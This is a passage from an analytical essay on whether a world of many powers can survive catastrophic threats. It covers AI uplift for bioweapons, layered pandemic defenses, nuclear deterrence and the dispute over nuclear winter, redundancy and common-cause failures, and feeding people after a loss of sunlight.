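AI may still have helped. With so few successes, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps of the tasks. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. But it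 makes a very large benefit for beginners unlikely, at least with the models of that summer.

The trial was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the hardest parts, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants practiced the tasks separately without having to join them into one project. But it may understate the danger in other ways. Many participants used the models clumsily (40 percent never uploaded a picture of their work), a trained biologist might have gained more, and later models are considerably more capable.

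Developers have been more alarmed. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested its models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues' range includes a doubling but not a tripling. He also thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in another science or engineering through the whole process. Amodei was judging his own company's products, and he doesn't say how Anthropic measured the gain. The trial is better evidence about beginners in 2025, but his assessment covers newer models than the trial tested.

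Anthropic has added a second program that blocks dangerous answers. For some models, this program accounts for nearly 5 percent of the running cost. Amodei worries that competitors will drop such filters to save money, since no law requires companies to keep them.

### What it would take for defense to win

Defenders in biology have one advantage that is easy to overlook. They don't have to stop every infection. Let R be the number of people whom each infected person infects. If R is above 1 the epidemic grows, and if it is below 1 the epidemic dies out. Several imperfect measures can therefore add up to a complete defense. If isolating the sick prevents 30 percent of infections, masks prevent 30 percent of the remainder and cleaner air 40 percent of what is left after that, a disease with an R of 3 drops to

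3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.88,

and the outbreak shrinks. Measles has an R of about 15 in a population without immunity. The same measures would leave it at 4.4, and stopping it would require preventing more than 93 percent of infections. The example also assumes that the measures work independently and that people keep using them, which many did not in the second year of Covid-19.

**Early detection** leaves more time for every other response. Laboratories usually test for diseases they already know. Esvelt proposes that they also sequence all the genetic material in their samples and look for anything growing exponentially, which would reveal diseases nobody had thought to test for. A tenfold improvement in sensitivity lets them notice an outbreak 3.3 doublings earlier, or about 13 days if cases double every four days. Those extra days help little if nobody uses them. South African scientists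 sequenced the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, but Esvelt notes that a hundred days later it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. No worldwide network of the kind he proposes exists yet.

**Protective equipment** is meant to let workers keep supplying food, water and electricity when the disease would otherwise make it too dangerous to go to work. Esvelt estimates that about 10 percent of Americans, some 34 million people including health workers, would need it. He proposes a comfortable mask with a battery-powered pump that pushes filtered air to the wearer. He roughly estimates that it could cut a very heavy exposure to measles from as many as 10,000 infectious units to between one and six. That would still be enough to infect some wearers, so he would add germicidal lamps inside the mask.

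The measured effect of ordinary masks is far smaller. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, where promoting masks raised the share of people wearing them from 13 to 42 percent and reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9 percent. The trial is better evidence about persuading people to wear masks than about how well a good respirator protects a trained worker. Better equipment needs no scientific breakthrough, but in 2022 nobody had developed a cheap version that untrained people could wear all day, and governments would have to buy millions before an outbreak. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a follow-up to Esvelt's paper, again put such equipment among the main defenses.

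**Air disinfection** works even if nobody knows there is an epidemic. Certain ultraviolet lamps kill germs in the air but barely penetrate the outer layer of skin or the surface of the eye. Esvelt cites tests in which a dose below 1/200 of the daily US exposure limit for skin removed about 90 percent of germs. When he wrote, nobody had shown that these lamps stop people from infecting one another. He thought the lamps alone would probably fail against a disease as contagious as measles.

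A real building is a harder test for germicidal lamps. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults* (Shoubridge et al., 2025) reports a trial in four Australian care homes. The trial found no significant difference on its main measure, though a secondary analysis found about 12 percent fewer respiratory infections. One possible reason for the weak result is that lamps clean only the air in the rooms where they hang.

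**Fast vaccines** can end an epidemic, but they are a good defense only if other measures slow its spread first. Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genetic sequence, but the first British approval of a Covid-19 vaccine came 326 days after the sequence was published. The G7 governments want to cut this to 100 days. If cases double every four days, 100 days allow 25 doublings, which turn one case into more than 33 million. If masks and cleaner air stretch the doubling time to 20 days, there are only five doublings, and one case becomes 32.

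Estimates of how many deaths the Covid-19 vaccines prevented vary widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) puts the number at 14.4 million in one year, or 19.8 million when counting excess deaths. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) puts it at 2.5 million over more than four years. Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about how deadly the virus was to unvaccinated people. Even the larger estimates are for a virus that scientists could make a vaccine against quickly. They still have none for HIV after more than forty years, and an attacker could choose a disease because it is hard to vaccinate against. Production capacity is also less secure than it was. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on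 mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest kind to design.

The attacker's goal determines whether these defenses could make biology defense-dominant. Someone who wants to make a few hundred people ill will probably always need less money than the defender. Someone who wants to bring down several states would have to defeat detection, respirators, clean air and vaccines together, and could fail even with a large budget. Defenders could therefore fail to stop small outbreaks but still stop attacks large enough to threaten a plural order. They are far from that now, because the most promising measures are either unproven in everyday use or not yet available in sufficient numbers.

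The expense may be easier to bear than that of a missile shield, because the same measures prevent colds and influenza. Esvelt estimates that common infectious diseases cost the United States about $300 billion a year, or $2,000 per worker. But he prices lamps covering 100 square meters at $10,000 to $20,000 a year. If ten people work in that space, the lamps cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker a year, so they would have to prevent at least half of those losses to pay for themselves. At 2022 prices, employers would have had little reason to install them without a subsidy.

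Defenses that only one power has could also make matters worse. Governments have avoided contagious weapons partly because the disease would spread to their own people. If a state had quietly vaccinated its population, or protected its workers and buildings, while its rivals had not, it would have less to fear from an epidemic and might expect to end up stronger than its rivals. Powers that want a world of many powers to last therefore have a selfish reason to share vaccines and respirator designs with their rivals.

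## Nuclear weapons: offense dominance that several powers have survived

No country can stop a large nuclear missile attack. Warheads from another continent arrive in about half an hour, often among decoys, and a defender who intercepts nine out of ten may still lose a city to the tenth. If a world of many powers could last only by protecting its cities from the worst weapons, it should have ended soon after 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, ending the American monopoly. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one against another. This record is a problem for the view that defense must have the advantage where worst-case damage is high.

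### Safety without a shield

The usual explanation is second-strike capability, which means that a country could suffer a surprise nuclear attack and still do unbearable damage in return. For this, some of its weapons must survive, and so must someone with the authority to use them. The order has to reach the crews, the missiles have to work, and enough of them have to get past the attacker's defenses. If the country starts with N warheads, the number that arrive is

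N × s × c × w × (1 − d),

where s is the share that survives the attack, c the share whose crews receive the order, w the share that work and d the share that the attacker shoots down.

Suppose Eastland has 600 warheads on land and 400 on submarines, with half of the submarine warheads at sea. Northland attacks without warning and destroys nine-tenths of the land missiles and every submarine in port. Eastland still has 60 + 200 = 260 warheads. If 80 percent of the crews receive the order to fire and 90 percent of the missiles work, 187 warheads reach Northland, which has no missile defense. Northland loses most of its cities, even though its surprise attack went almost as well as it could have. OTA estimated that an attack on a single large city, Detroit or Leningrad, could kill between 220,000 and 2.5 million people.

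In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this situation is equivalent to one in which defense has the advantage. He agreed that nobody can defend against nuclear weapons, but called this "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence". Security was cheap, since the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national income on deterring a direct attack, and both sides could be secure at once. A country could cancel out a rival's heavy spending on weapons for a disarming first strike by spending much less on protecting its own forces. In a crisis, neither side gained by shooting first. Submarines fit this argument best, because one side's submarine missiles can't destroy the other side's submarines, so neither has to respond when the other builds more.

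The offense-defense balance depends on the attacker's goal, which is why Jervis's verdict can hold even though no city is safe. If Northland only wants to burn ten of Eastland's cities, a few dozen missiles are enough, and Eastland would need a nearly perfect shield to stop them, so the balance for that goal is far below 1. If Northland wants to conquer Eastland and keep its own cities, it has to find or intercept almost every warhead Eastland owns. That costs far more than hiding them, so the balance for conquest is well above 1. A plural order is made of independent powers, so whether a single power can take over depends on the balance for conquest.

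This kind of protection has limits. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, distinguished deterring a direct attack from using the threat of nuclear war to deter other serious provocations. The distinction mattered for West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany among far stronger Warsaw Pact forces. American planners struggled to say what a president would do if those forces destroyed a division on its way to the city (Texas National Security Review, *Book Review Roundtable*). The Soviet Union could easily believe that Americans would retaliate for an attack on New York, but had more reason to doubt that they would risk New York to defend Berlin.

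A more serious weakness of deterrence is that it gives no protection once it fails. A wall with a hole in it still keeps some attackers out, but a country that relied on retaliation can only strike back, which doesn't reduce the damage it suffers. Worst-case damage therefore still matters, even if defenders have the advantage against conquest.

### Famine and the dispute over soot

Most of the deaths in recent estimates of nuclear war come from hunger. Bombs dropped on cities start fires, which may merge into a firestorm, a single large fire whose rising hot air carries soot many kilometers up. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere but can't reach the soot higher up, which sunlight warms and lifts further. This soot spreads around the world and dims the sun for years. Scientists in the 1980s called the result nuclear winter.

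Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated the famine by linking computer models of climate, crops and fisheries. They put a chosen quantity of soot into the climate model, which calculated temperature, sunlight and rainfall for the next 15 years. The crop model used these to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the fishery model did the same for catches of sea fish. In their main case, countries stop trading food, people eat all the stored food in the first year, and half the crops that now feed livestock go to people instead. They then calculated how many people each country could keep alive in the second year on 1,911 kilocalories a day if everyone else got nothing.

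| War | Soot | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small | 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, large | 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, allies, Russia and China | 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

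The calculation covers countries that had 6.7 billion people in 2010. The small war would starve about 4 percent of them, a loss that states have survived in epidemics. The large war between India and Pakistan would starve 37 percent, close to the Black Death's share. The war among the great powers would starve 80 percent, more than five times Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. Food supplies in China, France, Russia and the United States would fall by at least 98 percent, so the powers in today's plural order would be among the worst hit. Australia would do much better because its wheat would still grow.

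These numbers depend heavily on politics. If countries shared food evenly, wasted none and fed people all the crops that livestock now eat, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Xia and colleagues did not account for farmers switching to hardier crops or for emergency foods that need little light. But they also left out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would make the famine worse.

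Their estimates also start from an assumed quantity of soot, which is the most disputed number. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups that studied a regional war. Mills and colleagues (2014), at universities and a civilian research center, concluded that it would cause a global nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, found much smaller effects. Their paper, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, first modeled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, and then the climate. In their simulations, far less soot rose high enough to stay in the atmosphere for long.

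Tarshish and Romps (2022) later cast doubt on the Los Alamos result because the simulation left out the heat released when moisture condenses in a rising plume, which pushes the smoke higher. They found that with moisture included, firestorm smoke can reach the stratosphere, where it lasts for years. Their finding doesn't settle whether firestorms would form. Hiroshima had one and Nagasaki did not, and modern cities have more concrete and less wood than either had.

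Large forest fires are the nearest thing to a test of the models. Smoke from the Canadian fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose high into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, as the models predict. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 1/250 of the amount for the smallest war in the table.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that since the 1980s university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because severe cooling would make a first strike look suicidal and weaken the case for the weapons they design. He also complains that the laboratory scientists don't work with their civilian colleagues. He may be right on both counts, but we can't infer how much soot a burning city would produce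 from where a scientist works.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress commissioned, did not take a side. The committee ran no models of its own. It found the most uncertainty in the first and last steps, how cities burn and how people react, and warned that errors accumulate from step to step. If four successive steps could each be wrong by a factor of two, the final answer could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in the table, because the committee thinks countries would probably use about half of their arsenals. Newer research often starts from the same disputed soot estimates. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, finds that even a regional war would cause thousands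 of extra deaths from damage to the ozone layer, but it uses earlier simulations with 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot.

Xia and colleagues' totals are therefore unreliable as forecasts, but they can still set the ceiling, which has to cover even unlikely losses. Someone who gives the pessimists only a one-in-ten chance of being right about soot still has to put the ceiling at billions of deaths, provided they think an attack on this scale is at all likely once nuclear war begins. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027, the first since 1988.

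Who is at risk also depends on the disputed question of whether nuclear winter would follow. A war between the United States and Russia could destroy both but, without nuclear winter, leave Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa standing, so a world of many powers might continue. If nuclear winter did follow, most countries that took no part in the war would starve too.

Severe cooling would also harm the attacker. Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who introduced the idea of nuclear winter, argued that smoke from Soviet cities would threaten the United States even if no Soviet missile reached it. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) repeats the argument under the name "self-assured destruction". The cooling would in effect be retaliation that a first strike could not prevent. But it can deter only leaders who believe it would happen, and leaders can use the scientific dispute as an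 excuse to dismiss it.

### Four conditions, and how much was luck

Nuclear coexistence has depended on there being few nuclear powers, attackers whom the victim could identify, leaders with something to lose, and forces that would survive a first strike. None of these conditions has been completely reliable.

Only nine states and no terrorist groups have nuclear weapons, because a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and the factories that make them are expensive and hard to hide. But nine states form 36 pairs, compared with one pair when there were only two nuclear states. Most of these pairs have no quarrel, but India and Pakistan do. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody was hurt, and Pakistan did not fire back. Trying to keep the number of nuclear states small can also be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United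 States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

**Known attackers.** Radar can trace a missile back to its launch site, and for most of the Cold War each superpower had only one plausible suspect. But this also means that a false alarm immediately implicates that suspect. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who had his nuclear briefcase open before officers concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar crews. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI systems could produce elaborate deceptions that hide what a state is doing, which would make such confusion harder to clear up.

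**Leaders with something to lose.** On October 26, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Fidel Castro urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded Cuba, although Cuba would probably have been destroyed. Khrushchev was alarmed and refused. The next day, American ships dropped small practice charges near a Soviet submarine to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. According to one officer on board, its exhausted captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo before Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be traveling with them, helped calm him down. If this is true, peace briefly depended on Arkhipov, whom neither government had consulted. Others who served in the flotilla doubt that the captain came so close to using the torpedo.

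A government whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike has time to check a warning, because it knows it can retaliate later. In November 1979 American screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the warning computers. Officers checked satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and called off the alert within minutes. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellite's sensors had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket flames.

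These episodes support different conclusions. In 1979 the safeguards worked as designed, whereas Arkhipov was on the submarine by chance. The other cases fall somewhere in between. Petrov, for example, had superiors who might also have doubted the warning. Suppose the world has had five alarms that each had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through all five would have been 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Survival would then have been the most likely outcome, but a 23 percent chance of nuclear war over the next few decades would still be far too high.

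The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, usually considered the most dangerous nuclear crisis, came before the Soviet Union had a secure nuclear force. The Soviets had only a few dozen missiles on their own soil that could reach the United States, and many were slow to prepare and easy to destroy. The timing fits the view that secure forces made later crises safer. The crisis also suggests that retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter leaders, because President Kennedy held back when his advisers couldn't promise that none of those missiles would hit.

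New technology threatens the survival of these forces more than it threatens the other conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues list several possible breakthroughs, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide and AI systems that find every mobile missile launcher. No government is known to have either. Suppose Northland could find and destroy nine-tenths of Eastland's submarines at sea. Only 80 of Eastland's warheads would survive, and 58 would reach Northland. Most leaders would still find that intolerable, but the margin would be much thinner. Cyberattacks on nuclear command could reduce the number further by keeping orders from reaching the crews.

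Eastland would react long before anyone tried such an attack. It could build more warheads or move them more often. It could also plan to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack, before they could be destroyed. That would restore the threat of retaliation, but another false alarm like the one in 1983 could then start a war. Finding an opponent's submarines is therefore dangerous even for a country that never means to attack them. A rival might also strike before the technology is ready because it fears being helpless afterward.

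### When protection alarms the other side

In most domains, people are safer if they can absorb an attack. With nuclear weapons, each side relies on being able to hurt the other for its security, so protecting one side can remove the other's security. Jervis called this a reversal of common sense, in which the weapons that count as offensive provide defense.

Suppose Northland builds a shield that can stop 50 warheads. If Eastland attacks first with all 1,000 of its warheads and 900 work, 850 get through. If Northland attacks first, Eastland retaliates with 187 warheads and 137 get through. If Northland can also find Eastland's submarines, the retaliation shrinks to 58 warheads and only eight get through. The shield would therefore barely help Northland if it waited to be attacked, but could protect it if it struck first and had also found the submarines. Eastland has to worry about the shield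 and the submarine hunting together, even though neither would be enough alone.

This was one of the main arguments for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. Its supporters also argued that shields would waste money, since an opponent could add warheads and decoys for less than it cost to stop them. The two arguments are compatible even though a useless shield is no threat, because a government planning for its own survival has to allow for the chance that the shield works, and it may build hundreds of extra warheads in case it does.

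Opponents of the treaty found it perverse to leave one's own citizens exposed on purpose. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, argued that the United States should care more about keeping Americans alive than about being able to kill Russians. He thought deterrence might fail through accident or madness, and a country without defenses would then have no other protection. Defenses might also stop a single missile launched by mistake or a small attack by a new nuclear state. If both superpowers had good defenses, each could be safe without threatening to kill millions of civilians.

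Both sides can cite later events. The treaty did not stop the offensive arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 warheads in 1972 to about 40,000 in 1986. The United States left the treaty in 2002, partly out of concern about small arsenals such as North Korea's. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled new weapons designed to get around missile defenses and presented them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

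Brennan's side has the better argument about small shields. Interceptors that can stop five warheads barely weaken a force that can deliver 187, and they could save a city from a missile launched by mistake. But a rival can't be sure the shield will stay small, since factories that make 50 interceptors can go on to make 500. The effect on deterrence also depends on what the shield covers. Interceptors around missile silos help deterrence by making a first strike harder, whereas interceptors around cities weaken retaliation. The Soviet Union placed its permitted site around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and shut the system down within months of completing it.

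In the 1980s Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Ronald Reagan, said that any larger missile shield had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and that adding to it had to cost less than adding the missiles to overcome it. The cost condition requires the balance for protecting cities to rise above 1, and no shield has met it against a large arsenal. Even if one did, the two sides would still have to get through the years when only one of them had it.

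Civil defense raises the same problem in a milder form. A paper for the Cato Institute describes "crisis relocation", a plan to evacuate American cities before an expected attack, and notes that it appealed partly because it made nuclear war seem possible to fight. Kahn, whose table of postwar recovery had no point of no return, favored shelters and evacuation because a president who could protect the population could more credibly threaten war over an ally. But an opponent who saw Chicago and New York emptying during a crisis might conclude that an American attack was coming and decide to strike first.

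It is doubtful that these plans would save many people. OTA pointed out that people in shelters also need food, water, medicine and sanitation, and that nobody can reliably predict which places will be safe. Stocks of food and medicine and other basic preparations seem unlikely to frighten a rival, because nobody would mistake them for a plan to win a war. Protection becomes dangerous when it is, or appears to be, good enough to change what a leader is willing to risk.

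### Could another domain be stable in the same way?

For another domain with a high damage ceiling to be stable like this, a victim of the worst attack would need to know who attacked and have enough left to retaliate. Everyone capable of such an attack would have to value something that the victim could destroy. None of them could have protection that the others lacked, such as a vaccine or a shield. False alarms and accidents would have to be rare, and people would need time to catch them.

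A contagious weapon that only a few governments could make might meet some of these conditions, though its victims might never learn who had used it. The threat of retaliation would offer almost no protection once Esvelt's zealots could make one too.

Accidents would also be harder to survive. In 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up over the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium across the fields, but there was no nuclear explosion, because engineers had designed the bombs not to produce one by accident. By contrast, a contagious pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can start the same epidemic as one released on purpose.

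## How resilience and redundancy lower a ceiling

A society that cannot stop an attack may still limit the damage. A hospital with paper records and a generator can keep treating patients during a cyberattack while technicians restore its computers. Neither precaution makes the hackers' work harder, but if enough organizations prepare this way, a world of many powers can last even if attackers usually get into their systems.

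### Four chances to limit the harm

A government can prevent an attack by arresting the people planning it, keeping materials from them or persuading them that they would be punished. Once an attack begins, defenses such as firewalls and vaccines can block it. If it succeeds anyway, people can keep functioning while the damage lasts and recover afterwards.

Absorption and recovery lower the severity ceiling. Prevention and blocking mostly don't, because the ceiling measures the damage from an attack that has succeeded. Absorption and recovery also shift the offense-defense balance toward the defender when the attacker has large goals. Suppose it costs $20 million to black out a country for a day, and every hospital and waterworks then installs a generator and a month's fuel. Someone who only wants to embarrass the government still pays $20 million. Someone who wants to bring the government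 down has to keep the power off for more than a month while crews work to restore it, which may cost fifty times as much or be impossible. Cyberattacks on that country would then be defense-dominant when the goal is to bring down the government, even though they would still be offense-dominant when the goal is a short disruption.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide defence into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide measures against harm done with AI into avoidance, defence and remedy. In one example, a criminal uses an AI system to write emails that trick an arms company's staff into giving him access to secret files.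 The company can avoid this by making its employees' contact details hard to find, and defend against it by training them to recognize such emails. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files doesn't know which designs to trust.

| | Example: cyberattack on a power grid | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Bernardi and colleagues | Effect on the ceiling |
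|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing | Countries agree to prosecute hackers | Prevention | Avoid | None |
| Blocking | Engineers find and patch flaws first | Prevention | Defend | Little or none |
| Absorbing | Hospitals run on backup power | Response | Remedy | Lowers it |
| Recovering | Crews have practiced restarting the grid | Response, or resilience after a global catastrophe | Remedy | Lowers it |

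Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors write the chance of extinction from a given danger as

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. For a plural order, e would be the chance that the loss passes the ruin threshold, which is surely higher.

If c is 0.2, g is 0.1 and e is 0.05, then p is 0.001. Lowering e by 0.025 halves p, but lowering c by the same amount reduces p by only an eighth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times for a given sum. After a large asteroid strike, for instance, g is close to 1 and almost impossible to lower, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. Each layer also gets more expensive to improve as the easy measures run out, so they recommend dividing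 a large budget among all three.

This rule gives no weight to deaths in disasters that fall short of extinction. Preventing an epidemic saves everyone it would have killed, including people who would not have reached a well-stocked shelter. A government that also cares about smaller disasters should spend more on prevention than the rule suggests.

One disaster can also weaken the defenses against the next. In 1977 a bomb at an airport in the Canary Islands diverted flights to the small airport on Tenerife. Parked planes blocked its taxiway, so departing jets had to taxi along the runway, where two of them collided in fog and 583 people died. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer, since the power cut could make it unreadable.

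### What a spare copy is worth

Redundancy is spare capacity that takes over when a part fails. If a hospital has three generators that fail independently, each with a 0.1 chance of failing when needed, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now let the three generators run the same control software, with a flaw that has a 0.02 chance of disabling all of them at once. The chance of losing all power is

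0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

which is 21 times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With n generators, a 0.1 chance that each fails by itself and a chance s of the shared flaw, the formula is s + (1 − s) × 0.1ⁿ. More generators shrink only the second term. A fourth one brings the total down from 0.0210 to 0.0201, and even a hundred would leave it at 0.02.

Buying three different makes helps far more. If each make has its own flaw with the same 0.02 chance of striking, a single generator fails with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118. All three fail with probability 0.118³, or about 0.0016, roughly one-thirteenth the probability for three identical generators.

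The difference is larger when the threat is an attacker rather than an accident. Hackers look for shared flaws, and a flaw that has a 2 percent chance of causing trouble by accident has a close to 100 percent chance of causing failure once a hacker finds it, whereas with three makes he has to find three flaws.

Backups that are too alike can fail together, as they did in the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike sells a program that watches computers for signs of intruders, and that morning it sent customers a faulty update. The file made the program look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and Windows crashed, while Macs and Linux machines kept working. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, too late for the computers that had already crashed. Standby servers in another city didn't help a company if they ran the same program, because the update had reached them too.

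The 8.5 million crashed computers were less than 1 percent of those running Windows, according to Microsoft. But CrowdStrike's customers were mostly large organizations that many people depended on, including airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews could not catch up. Thousands of organizations had made themselves safer against hackers by installing CrowdStrike's security program, but sharing it also meant that one fault could disrupt them all at the same time.

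CrowdStrike has since begun sending such updates to a few customers first and to the rest later. This is an easy way to add diversity, since the computers can run the same software as long as they don't all change at once. But when a new attack is spreading, the customers updated later wait longer for protection.

Extra copies also increase the risk when an attacker needs only one of them. If a hospital keeps patient records in three places, and a thief has an independent 0.1 chance of breaking into each, the chance that he gets the records is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Likewise, storing a dangerous virus in more laboratories raises the chance that someone steals it.

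### Feeding people after a loss of sunlight

Generators and standby servers protect against losses that were never likely to end a world of many powers. Nuclear winter is a much harder test of resilience. Xia and her colleagues estimate that a war among the great powers would leave 5.3 billion people without food, but their estimate does not account for hardier crops and emergency foods.

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, asked how many people the world could feed if it changed what it grew and ate. They used estimated harvests after such a war and a computer model to work out the best use of the remaining food, month by month for ten years. The percentages below are the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing.

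| Measures, each added to those above | No trade in food | Trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | No figure |
| Less waste, and crops moved from livestock and biofuel to people | 29% | 52% |
| Stores saved for the coldest years, and people fed before livestock | 51% | 69% |
| New foods on a large scale | 68% | 109% |

The new foods are cold-tolerant crops planted in the tropics, crops grown in simple greenhouses, seaweed, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and edible bacteria that feed on natural gas. The estimates assume that governments spend $30 million to $300 million beforehand, less than 4 cents for each person alive, on research and pilot plants.

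In a world of 7.8 billion people, the new foods would cut the number without food from 6.6 billion to 2.5 billion if countries stop trading, and to zero if they keep trading. Losing 2.5 billion people would still mean losing about a third of humanity, twice Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. So the new foods could lower the ceiling by billions of deaths, but they would bring it below that threshold only if countries also kept trading.

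Rivers and colleagues call their analysis a best case. They leave out deaths from the bombs, frozen water pipes, failed power grids and food riots. Some of the factories their analysis relies on don't exist. Building enough seaweed farms would take about 70,000 tonnes of rope a day, roughly 300 times the world's production rate in 2016. They also doubt that trade would continue without agreements made in advance, since governments banned food exports in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022 in response to far smaller shortages.

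Imports are a kind of redundancy, because a country whose harvest fails can buy food from another. They work badly when harvests fail everywhere for the same reason. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans after a war between India and Pakistan that produces 37 million tonnes of soot. Most countries lose 50 to 100 percent of their imports, mainly because the resulting cold hits the big exporters together. In another scenario, a worldwide loss of electricity and industry reduces the typical wheat harvest by a similar amount, but the damage is more evenly spread and most countries lose 25 to 50 percent of their imports. The model cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest, but a real government would probably cut them by more to feed its own people first.

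A country with large stores has more time to adapt. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, imagines that every crop in the world dies overnight and asks whether the United States could feed itself without trade. In September, just before the main harvest, American food stocks would last 21 to 22 months if people wasted little, ate 2,100 kilocalories a day and slaughtered their livestock. In December they would last almost 70 months. Before the stocks ran out, the country would have to build factories that grow bacteria for food on natural gas, at a cost of about $530 billion. The factories would use around 16 percent of American gas production and 6 percent of the electricity. Richards thinks this is probably possible, with little room for error in the September case.

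The time limit may be too tight outside the United States. Most countries have much smaller food stores, and *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that plants making protein from methane would take 2.5 to 4.5 years to meet the world's protein needs.

Richards also assumes that the disaster harms only agriculture, so that he can study the food problem separately. A nuclear war would break this assumption, because the bombs that darkened the sky would also hit pipelines, power stations and the engineers who were supposed to build the new plants. This is a common-cause failure, in which the same event causes the food shortage and damages the means of surviving it. The plan is more believable after a volcanic eruption, or in a country that the war had spared.

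Much of this research comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which exists to promote such preparations. Critics suspect that it overestimates both harvest losses and how well its remedies would work. In a reply to one outside assessment, *resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter*, ALLFED argues that the assessment underestimates the odds of nuclear war and the number of detonations if one happens. Those estimates affect how much to spend on preparations, but not whether the foods would work. Critics also point out that a milder loss of sunlight is more likely than the worst one. In the milder case, enough food might remain for everyone, and an agreement to share it could save more lives than growing seaweed.

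Nobody has tried to feed a country this way, so the percentages in the table are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Preparing is still worthwhile, because $300 million is very little to spend for even a small chance that the estimates are half right. But a government should not treat the 109 percent as protection it already has.

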